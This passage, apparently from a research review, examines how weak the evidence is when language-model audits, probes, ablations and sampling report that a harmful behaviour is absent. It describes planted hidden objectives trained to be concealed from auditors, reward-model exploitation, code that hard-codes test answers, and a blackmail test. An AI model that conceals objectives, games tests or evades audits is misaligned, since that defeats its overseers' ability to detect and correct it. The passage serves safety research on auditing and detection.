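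1. They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer.
2. They take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a straight line to these ten, after a transformation based on extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums), and extend it to the larger number of prompts.

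They tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all settings for this kind of information, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 34% of forecasts were too low.

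Such a forecast can warn developers that a behaviour unseen in the test will appear in wider use, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence. It assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the line continues beyond the test data. A hidden behaviour with a specific trigger would break the second assumption, because ordinary test prompts need not show any trend towards it.

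Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how often a single prompt leads to a harmful answer in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With that many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if no answer was harmful. But the judge used in the study flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of Llama's 74%.

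Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the alteration made 10,000 times as probable counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates of about one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

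This efficiency helps less with claims of absence. If the altered model seldom gives the kinds of harmful answers that the original model gives, most runs will miss them and the estimate will usually be too low, even though it is correct on average. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, but they left out the requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so the comparison does not test the estimates where the rate is lowest.

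Rewording a request can also change the rate. The estimated rate for the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion for one request but 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low for other wordings.

The method requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that needs only the model's answers. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of prompts, generate new prompts similar to those, find the most extreme tenth again, and multiply the shares, so three rounds reach a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers. The probabilities refer to artificial strings of words defined by another model's vocabulary, and Eshra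 and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a guaranteed bound on the harm rate, but it is a lower bound rather than an upper one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers to a prompt form a tree with a known probability on each branch. The method searches for branches that contain forbidden phrases and adds up their probabilities. Any branches it misses can only increase the total, so the harm rate is at least that high.

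In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of zero to 4.9% for their rate. With the same amount of computation, the search proved that the rate was at least six in ten million. That rules out a rate of exactly zero but doesn't lower the 4.9% upper limit. In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound, which would be 1 minus the total probability of all the complete answers found harmless. But a model can phrase a long answer in so many ways that a feasible search would usually cover very little of the total probability.

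A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token a nonzero probability, so in theory it can produce any text. Unless the developer restricts which tokens it can choose, an exact zero is an unrealistic standard, and claims about its answers have to be about rates.

### Claims about every possible input

Sampling cannot establish that a model behaves well on every prompt. Establishing that would require either checking every input, which is impossible for a language model, or proving it from the model's weights.

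In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to construct such proofs for 151 very small models. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They studied the weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. This let them prove that a model is right on a whole group of inputs by checking a few simpler ones. Where they did not understand a component, they assumed that it reduced accuracy as much as possible.

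| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's basic structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a more detailed explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs cover all inputs at once but give weaker guarantees. A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs, when the real number is about 13,000. Some of the other short proofs could only guarantee an accuracy above roughly zero. The main obstacle was small errors in the parts of the model that Gross and colleagues could not explain. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless it can show why they cancel. That worst case grows quickly from one component to the next.

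By 2026, researchers had not overcome this obstacle for whole language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into features across many layers. In a model with only 33 million parameters, the method gives informative bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes compact proofs and verified circuits (parts of a network that provably reproduce its behaviour) as limited to small models. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found verified circuits in image-recognition networks, with guarantees that cover a continuous range of inputs around chosen examples.

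Proofs about larger models cover much less. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified which word a component attends to most when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. They used two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The largest changes covered were typically only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the guarantee does not extend to any other prompt. For deeper layers, the certificates also depend on an error estimate from sampling, plus a safety margin.

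A proof also needs an exact definition of the event. Gross and colleagues had one because their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has one correct answer. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden phrases in several of their experiments. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) restricts its computer-checked claims to a stated task and set of inputs, and does not aim to verify language models as a whole. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of a deceptive or dangerous answer.

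Interpretability tools might let auditors look for a dangerous feature inside the model instead of defining every dangerous answer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on how far such tools can depart from the model when someone replaces words in a prompt with synonyms. They worked mainly on GPT-2, one layer at a time because current methods cannot handle the full model. Retraining one tool reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 under such changes. They also point out that even a perfectly accurate tool may have no feature for some unsafe concept, and an auditor using it would then find nothing whether or not the model contains that concept.

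## Claims that a mechanism is absent, in brains and language models

A brain scan can show no trace of a process that is present, just as an auditor's interpretability tool can lack a feature for a concept that a language model represents. In both fields, an equivalence test can support the claim that a measure shows no effect. Concluding that a mechanism (a set of parts whose interactions produce some behaviour) is absent also requires assuming that the measure would have responded if the mechanism had been present.

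That assumption usually has several parts. Suppose researchers disrupt one component of a system and the behaviour does not change. They assign an 80% chance to each of three conditions: they chose the right component, they disrupted it strongly enough, and no other component took over. If these conditions are independent, the experiment would reveal a real mechanism only 51% of the time, even with unlimited data. A null result then favours absence by only about 2 to 1. More trials would narrow the confidence interval but not improve this ratio.

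### Reading information out

One way to test for a mechanism is to look for the information it would need. Neuroscientists train a decoder, a statistical model that uses activity in a brain region to predict what a person is seeing or doing. If the decoder does no better than chance, they may conclude that the region does not represent that information.

The decoder can fail because the recording is too coarse. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, each usually containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. If half the neurons in a cube fire more when a person sees a face and the other half fire less, their total firing may not change.

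Researchers sometimes know that a brain scan must have missed something. A magnetic pulse to the visual part of the brain can make people see a brief flash, called a phosphene. At the right strength, the pulse produces a flash on some trials but not others, so something in the brain must differ between these trials. *Where are the fMRI correlates of phosphene perception* (2018) reports a failed attempt to use fMRI to find activity related to the flashes, and suggests that small pilot studies may lack the power to detect it. For a process that people cannot report, a similar result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the process is absent.

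In language models, the counterpart of a decoder is a probe. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a model records whether two statements agree by setting two activations to the same level (both high or both low) if they agree and to different levels if they do not. Each activation is then high half the time whether or not the statements agree, so the best-fitting weights are zero and a linear probe does no better than guessing, however much data it gets. A probe that can multiply the two activations together gets every case right. But a very flexible probe may compute the answer itself from the raw input, in which case its success is only weak evidence that the model represents the answer.

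Even when a probe finds information in a model, the model may not use it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, showed models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of giving that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind an explanation used the expert's opinion when the explanation didn't mention it.

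A decoder could tell from a language model's activations which answer the expert had named, accounting for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation on new questions. But erasing the decoded direction changed the model's prediction of the next word in the explanation at most about 0.3% as much as changing the expert's opinion did. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the information is "not established". The explanation could depend on other directions, a nonlinear code, or components that the test didn't cover.

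### Disrupting a part

Researchers can test what part of a brain or language model does by disrupting it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Neurologists have long studied lesions, areas of damage left by strokes or injuries. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) briefly disrupts a healthy brain with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. The equivalent in a language model is ablation of a whole component or a single direction in the activations.

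De Graaf and Sack (2011) argue in *Null results in TMS* that researchers are too quick to dismiss null results from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). Researchers often call these results meaningless because so many choices in the experiment could have been wrong. But brain mapping depends on null results, since a map that linked every region to every task would be useless. A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. If people perform just as well while TMS disrupts the region, that null result is evidence that the task does not require it.

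Such a null result is informative if the study meets three conditions. The coil has to be over the right spot, which researchers can check against a scan of the person's own brain. The pulses have to arrive at the right moment and be strong enough to change activity there, and the best evidence of this is that the same pulses impair another task known to depend on the region. Finally, the study has to be precise enough to exclude an effect that would matter. Even then, the result applies only to the task and site that the researchers tested.

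Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment show how much the type of intervention matters in a language model. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further (fine-tuned) on a narrow set of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical texts after two kinds of prompt, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful. He used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions, the "persona subspace", which he then removed in three ways.

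| Where Nadaf removed the persona subspace | Misaligned answers without removal | Misaligned answers with removal |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Activations, after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% |
| Weight updates, during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Removing random directions from the activations made almost no difference. If Nadaf had tried only the last method, he might have concluded that the subspace has nothing to do with misalignment. The comparison is imperfect because the runs in the last row also trained fewer of the model's weights. In the middle row, the remaining misalignment may come from other mechanisms, or the intervention may have been too weak. Nadaf says his data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

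Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment by editing the weights after training. Three different methods failed, but all three used the same set of directions, which overlap with the direction of misalignment about as little as random ones would. Nadaf never edited the directions in which fine-tuning had concentrated its changes. If the methods used the wrong directions, their three failures are little stronger evidence than a single failure that such editing does not work.

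### Redundancy and self-repair

If two parts can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing. An experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical. One of Eftekharizadeh's analyses divides a small model into 476 components, which form 113,050 pairs and almost 18 million groups of three.

Brains also reorganise after damage. The stroke study that favoured no long-term effect of damage to Broca's area involved people in recovery, and other regions of their brains may have taken over. It therefore does not show that Broca's area plays no part in healthy speech. TMS leaves little time for such reorganisation, but it cannot rule out a backup that already exists.

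When one component of a language model is ablated, other components often partly compensate, even though the model learns nothing between the ablation and the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. It cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who called this compensation the "hydra effect".

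Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Most language models rescale their activations to a standard size before predicting the next word, so deleting one contribution makes the others larger. Suppose the activations form a vector of length 10, and the part that favours the right answer has length 6, of which one component supplies 2. After rescaling to length 1, the part that favours the right answer is 0.60. Deleting the component reduces that part to 4 and the whole vector to about 8.9, which gives a rescaled value of 0.45. Without the adjustment for the shorter vector, it would be 0.40. Rescaling offsets about a quarter of the loss, although no component has changed what it does.

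Other layers can also restore what an edit removes, because they add to the same activations. In one of the weight edits, Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the output of six weight matrices. When he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared. When he added the persona direction to the activations, the preference for misaligned answers returned at the same strength as before the edit.

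An intervention can also lose its effect if training continues. Nadaf cites Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who penalised internal features linked to misalignment and saw the misalignment return during a second pass through the training data. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that a model came to represent a penalised trait along other directions. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace completely throughout training, the effect was more durable, with only 0.02% of answers misaligned after two passes. But this also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so he cannot say whether he removed a mechanism of misalignment or the model's general ability to adopt a bad character.

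### Comparing with controls

A control without the suspected mechanism shows what results to expect when the mechanism is absent. In TMS research, the control is often sham stimulation, in which the coil clicks but does not stimulate the brain. Discover Magazine describes experiments by Duecker and Sack in which the clicks alone made people respond faster, especially to targets on the same side as the coil.

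Placing the sham coil on the opposite side of the head from the real one can hide an effect of stimulation. Suppose real stimulation on the left slows responses to targets on the left by 10 milliseconds, while the coil's clicks speed them up by 10. If the sham coil is on the right, where its clicks do not speed up responses to those targets, the real and sham conditions will give the same response times even though the stimulation slowed responses.

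In language models, a control can be an intervention that lacks only the information in question. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation that produced an answer into the one that produced the explanation. This moved the next-word prediction by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's opinion. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different answer moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of their content. After a correction to the procedure, the remaining difference was −0.0017, with an interval that still allowed a real effect about 2% as large as that of changing the expert's opinion.

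Controls also have to match the intervention in strength. In a fourth model, an intervention passed Eftekharizadeh's test for a specific effect of the expert's opinion. But it had changed the activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, which could explain its larger effect. A control that is stronger than the intervention can instead make a real effect look unspecific.

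### A planted signal that tested half the instrument

Nadaf's claim about a missing geometric feature depends on a positive control. One account of emergent misalignment predicts a flat direction in the model's weights, along which training could move the model a long way with little effect on its ordinary predictions. Nadaf looked for one as follows:

1. He moved the weights along a candidate direction by five distances, from 0.25 to 4.
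2. At each distance, he measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed on 64 passages of text.
3. He fitted the formula change = *c* × distance^β. An ordinary direction has β = 2, and a flat one has a higher value.

The exponent β was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random directions. Nadaf checked that the method could detect a flat direction by fitting artificial curves with exponents of 2 and 4, and recovered 2.00 and 4.00.

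One appendix to his paper describes this as planting a signal in the real model, but according to the more detailed account of the method, the artificial curves do not involve the model. They therefore test step 3 but not steps 1 and 2. The random directions test the whole procedure, but only on a case where the right answer is 2. Nadaf would have needed a model with a known flat direction to establish what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The measurement is still good evidence that the tested directions are ordinary, because doubling the distance roughly quadrupled the change in predictions, as expected if β is 2.

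A second measure estimates the volume of the region around the current weights in which predictions barely change. It should be about 4 for an ordinary set of eight directions and close to zero for a flat set. The persona directions gave 0.0006, which would suggest flatness, but random directions, used as a control, gave 0.00006. Nadaf therefore did not treat the low value as evidence of flatness.

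### A bound that depended on the unit of analysis

Nadaf also asked whether an edit could remove a model's general tendency towards misalignment without damaging its ability to play a bad character on request. He measured how much each edit reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers and its preference for in-character text. If an edit removed only the misalignment, the first drop would be much larger than the second.

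| Directions removed | Drop in misalignment | Drop in portrayal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, with portrayal directions taken out | 0.23 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Misalignment, unmodified (control) | 0.42 | 0.83 | −0.41 |
| Portrayal (control) | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 |

The 95% interval for the first difference ran from −0.84 to 0.35, or from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations. Nadaf had set a margin of 0.4 standard deviations before the run. The interval fell within that margin, so he described the result as a "bounded absence".

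Nadaf then withdrew the bound. The 195 test items for misalignment came from only 75 prompts, and the 120 items for portrayal were five versions each of 24 prompts. Items from the same prompt are not independent. When he counted prompts instead, as he does elsewhere in the paper, the interval extended beyond the margin.

With 195 and 120 independent items, the usual formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 × √(1/195 + 1/120), or about 0.32 standard deviations, close to Nadaf's figure of 0.335. If items from the same prompt add no new information, the effective sample sizes are 75 and 24, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 0.66. The study would then be too small for a margin of 0.4.

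Without a bound on the effect, the result is only non-significant, so Nadaf claims too much in writing that it still establishes "an absence, not a bounded absence". The original margin of 0.4 standard deviations was also very wide. It is about 1.0 in the units of the table, which is more than any difference reported there. Even the control that Nadaf uses to show that the test can detect a large effect, at −0.75, would have counted as negligible.

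### Intervals of exactly zero

A coarse measure can miss a small effect entirely, and the result can look like perfect evidence of absence. Eftekharizadeh also checked whether erasing the decoded direction, or replacing its value, changed the explanations that the models wrote. The models always chose the most probable next word, so an edit that lowered the leading word's probability from 60% to 55% and raised the runner-up's from 30% to 35% would not change the text.

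In one set of runs, the change in the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons for the smallest of the three main models, and in 2,975 of 2,988 and 1,987 of 2,010 for the other two. Eftekharizadeh calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. If every value in a group is zero, every resample gives zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

Eftekharizadeh attributes such intervals to coarse output and does not count them as evidence of equivalence. The interval is too narrow even as a statement about the text. By the rule of three, if 300 independent comparisons all gave zero, edits could still change up to 1% of texts. A deliberately large edit did change the text, which shows that the intervention worked but not that the text would respond to the much smaller edits in the experiment.

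Next-word probabilities provide a finer measure. For the smallest of the main models, erasing the direction had an estimated effect of 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. This limits the effect to about 0.3% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion. The bound applies only to one direction in one layer, and to the first word of the explanation.

### Effects relative to what was possible

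An effect can also be small because the system did not allow a larger one. In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that plan each movement twice, once as joint angles and once as positions of the robot's hand. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the two plans may pass it on different sides. Sun and colleagues tested whether giving both planners the same random numbers would make the plans pass on the same side.

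They measured coordination as the rate of mismatches expected by chance minus the observed rate. If each planner goes left half the time, chance produces mismatches in 50% of cases, so perfect coordination gives an effect of 0.5. If each goes left 99% of the time, chance mismatches fall to 1.98% of cases, and the effect of perfect coordination is only 0.0198. Perfect coordination would then count as negligible in an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02.

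Sun and colleagues therefore divide the effect by its capacity, an upper limit that depends on how often each planner uses each side. For two sides, the capacity is

*C* = 2√{*q*(1 − *q*) × *p*(1 − *p*)},

where *q* and *p* are the shares of movements in which each planner goes left. They set the margin at 2% of capacity. As built-in zeros, they used controllers whose planners had no means of coordinating. For these, the estimated effect plus an allowance for sampling error was at most 1.44% of capacity. The weakest effect that they treated as real was 5.93%.

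The shared random numbers passed the equivalence test in both simulated environments, where the data excluded effects above 1.16% and 1.66% of capacity. The test did not find equivalence for methods that coordinated the planners. Sun and colleagues say they set the margin in advance, but they justify it by what the experiment could distinguish rather than by how much coordination would affect a robot's performance.

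Sun and colleagues' claim is stronger than most claims that a mechanism is absent because they also have a mathematical reason to expect no effect. They prove that the output of a perfectly trained planner would not depend on the random numbers, which contain no information about the movements the planners learn to imitate. In one of their controllers, sensitivity to the numbers fell by a factor of about 260 over 50,000 training steps.

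The proof does not cover the random numbers from which the planners start generating a movement. Sharing those numbers had an average effect of −0.5% of capacity across eight training runs in one environment, but the runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points), and the effect was positive in half of them and negative in the other half. In a simpler test system, changing how the planners represented movements shifted the effect by 90 percentage points and reversed its sign. The average was close to zero because a real mechanism worked in both directions.

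The measure of coordination can also miss a dependence between the planners' choices when there are three or more routes. Suppose one planner chooses each of three routes equally often. The second takes route 1 when the first does, but takes route 3 when the first takes route 2, and route 2 when the first takes route 3. The planners match a third of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so the measured effect is zero even though the first planner's choice completely determines the second's.

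If the capacity is close to zero, no result is informative. On an outside benchmark, the capacity was only 0.0055 because the planners almost always chose the same side anyway. Sun and colleagues had hoped that coordination would reduce the 1.57 percentage points of extra false alarms that occur when a task has several valid solutions. The estimated change was −0.03 points, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.86. This interval is compatible with no change, but also with removing almost two-thirds of the extra alarms.

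### Structure in random networks

The opposite error is to find a mechanism in a system that has none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where activity seemed to respond to the photographs. These spots appeared because the analysis did not correct for multiple tests. In a scan with 50,000 measurements, a threshold of 0.001 produces about 50 false positives.

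*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from language models and other neural networks. Researchers have found convincing features, circuits and explanations in untrained networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a probe trained on the activations of a random network predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The activations still carry information about the words in a review, so the probe can learn which activation patterns go with positive reviews.

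False positives also weaken null results, as they do in red-team campaigns. If a method often reports a mechanism in networks that have none, its failure to find one is weaker evidence that the mechanism is absent.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network gives a stronger result than all 20 randomised versions, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This comparison can also show that the usual assumption about chance is wrong. Nadaf found a similarity of 0.90 among the internal changes in three models fine-tuned on different topics. A simple calculation put the chance level at 0.014, but random changes of the same kind gave 0.11, which is about eight times as high, though still far below 0.90.

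If a probe reads sentiment no better from a trained network than from a random one, training has not made the information easier to read. But both networks may still contain the information, and the trained one may still use it.

### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers identifiability a deeper problem than chance findings, and correcting for chance does not solve it. A question is identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. The paper argues that common interpretability questions are not identifiable, because several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well. In very small networks, where researchers can check every candidate circuit, they have found many different ones that account for the same behaviour.

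Failing to find a particular mechanism does not show that a network lacks an ability, because another mechanism could produce it. For example, a network can test whether two numbers are equal by subtracting one from the other or by comparing them digit by digit. Showing that it contains no subtraction rules out only the first method, so it may still be able to test equality. Similarly, an auditor who finds no single direction for deception has not shown that the model cannot deceive, because deception could arise from several ordinary abilities working together.

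The paper distinguishes two causes, which need different remedies. Probes suffer mainly from underspecification, in which many statistical models fit the same activations. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simple explanations. Ablation suffers mainly from overdetermination, which researchers can address with a wider range of interventions, such as replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input. If at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can rule out perfect explanations but cannot introduce new ones. But researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate pathways that can substitute for each other.

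A claim that a function is absent must therefore cover every mechanism that could perform it. Sun and colleagues could do this for the shared random numbers because their proof applies to any planner that performs optimally in training, whatever its internal structure. Researchers can also bound the behaviour itself, since any mechanism that matters should eventually affect it, but the bound applies only to the kinds of input they tested. Both approaches require researchers to specify exactly which function they are looking for, so auditors searching for unknown behaviours cannot use them.

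## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Auditors searching for unknown behaviours cannot prove that none exist, but they can measure how often their methods detect a behaviour that is present. Researchers train a known behaviour into a language model, give the model to auditors without saying what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. The planted behaviour is a positive control for the audit, as moxifloxacin is for a thorough QT study. The auditors' success rate estimates the audit's detection rate, and a higher detection rate makes it more reassuring when a later audit finds nothing.

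### One model and four teams

Researchers call this exercise an auditing game. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a hidden objective. It exploited the errors of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Marks and colleagues planted the objective:

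1. They trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial to success. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the data that caused it. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with any detection rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result provides little evidence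 about other behaviours.

The same objective can be easier or harder to find depending on how researchers plant it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted an earlier model's objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained that model to resist questioning. They then tried two techniques that had worked on the earlier model. On that earlier model, asking it to write the user's next message had exposed the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" had exposed them in 11.4%.

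Neither technique succeeded on the copy in 100 attempts. This is strong evidence of a real difference for the second technique, because a technique with an 11.4% success rate would fail all 100 attempts less than once in 100,000 times. It is weak evidence for the first, because a technique with a 1.2% success rate would fail all 100 about 30% of the time.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured detection across many more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models are biased towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others uncritically praise users who work at Anthropic.

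They planted each behaviour in four ways, by combining two choices:

- **How the model learned the behaviour:** from conversations that demonstrate it, or from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.
- **How the model learned to conceal it:** by imitating answers that reveal nothing, or by a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any concealment training, and on about 2% after the stronger method of concealment training.

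The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in all 13 settings and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It had to end each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per setting. The table shows some of the results.

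| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written contexts in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
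| Chat, plus an attempt to make the target more honest by altering its activations | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools each use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked the target to continue a text, it never did. The detection rate therefore depends on both what a tool can reveal and how well the auditor uses it.

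Success rates also differed greatly between the training methods combined in the 58.0% average. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training and 82.6% of runs on those with stronger concealment training. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so these figures imply an average of about 31% for conversation-trained models. For conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

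Anthropic's earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a result in the same broad range. An agent that tests models through hundreds of conversations uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours (95% interval 35% to 93%).

### What interpretability tools added

Five of AuditBench's tools read or alter the target's activations. On the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker training in concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

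A tool can make an agent less successful by distracting it. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make a model more honest, the model often admitted to misalignment it did not have, and the agent followed false leads. An agent can also fail to understand good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, found features related to the format of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

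A sparse autoencoder also helped with a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. But with each of two of the tools that write many prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without access to activations.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, turn activations into text that an auditor can read. They consist of two modified copies of the target model:

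1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and improves the second copy's reconstructions.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training the first copy on ordinary summaries, which keeps its descriptions readable. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions still contain false details, such as quotations that are not in the text the model was reading.

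Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method in an audit by giving it to an AI agent investigating the model from the 2025 game. Anthropic reports that the agent, which had no access to the training data, discovered the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the method succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. The task was harder than AuditBench's because the agent had to find the cause behind dozens of odd behaviours. The method did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

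This is a clear improvement, but failing to find an objective with this method is almost no evidence that none exists. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit detects such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 17.5%.

The method also missed information that was certainly present. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions from 50 random points in each answer. The descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the answers stated it. In the audit of the 2025 model, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included individual preferences but never mentioned reward models. A null result therefore applies only to the layer and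 the parts of the text that the auditors examined.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour. An audit with AuditBench's best detection rate, 58%, would miss 84 of them. If the audit also wrongly flags 10% of the other 800 models, 720 of those would pass. Of the 804 models that pass, 84 (10.4%) would have a hidden behaviour, so a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20% to about 10%. With the 35.5% detection rate for chat alone, the probability would fall only to about 15% (129 of the 849 models that pass).

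In general, if *q* is the probability of a hidden behaviour before the audit, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability after a clean audit is

*q*(1 − *s*) / {*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)}.

The table gives the result for several detection rates, starting from 20%.

| Detection rate | No false positives | 10% false positives | 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
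| 22.2% (hardest models, average of all tools) | 16.3% | 17.8% | 21.7% |
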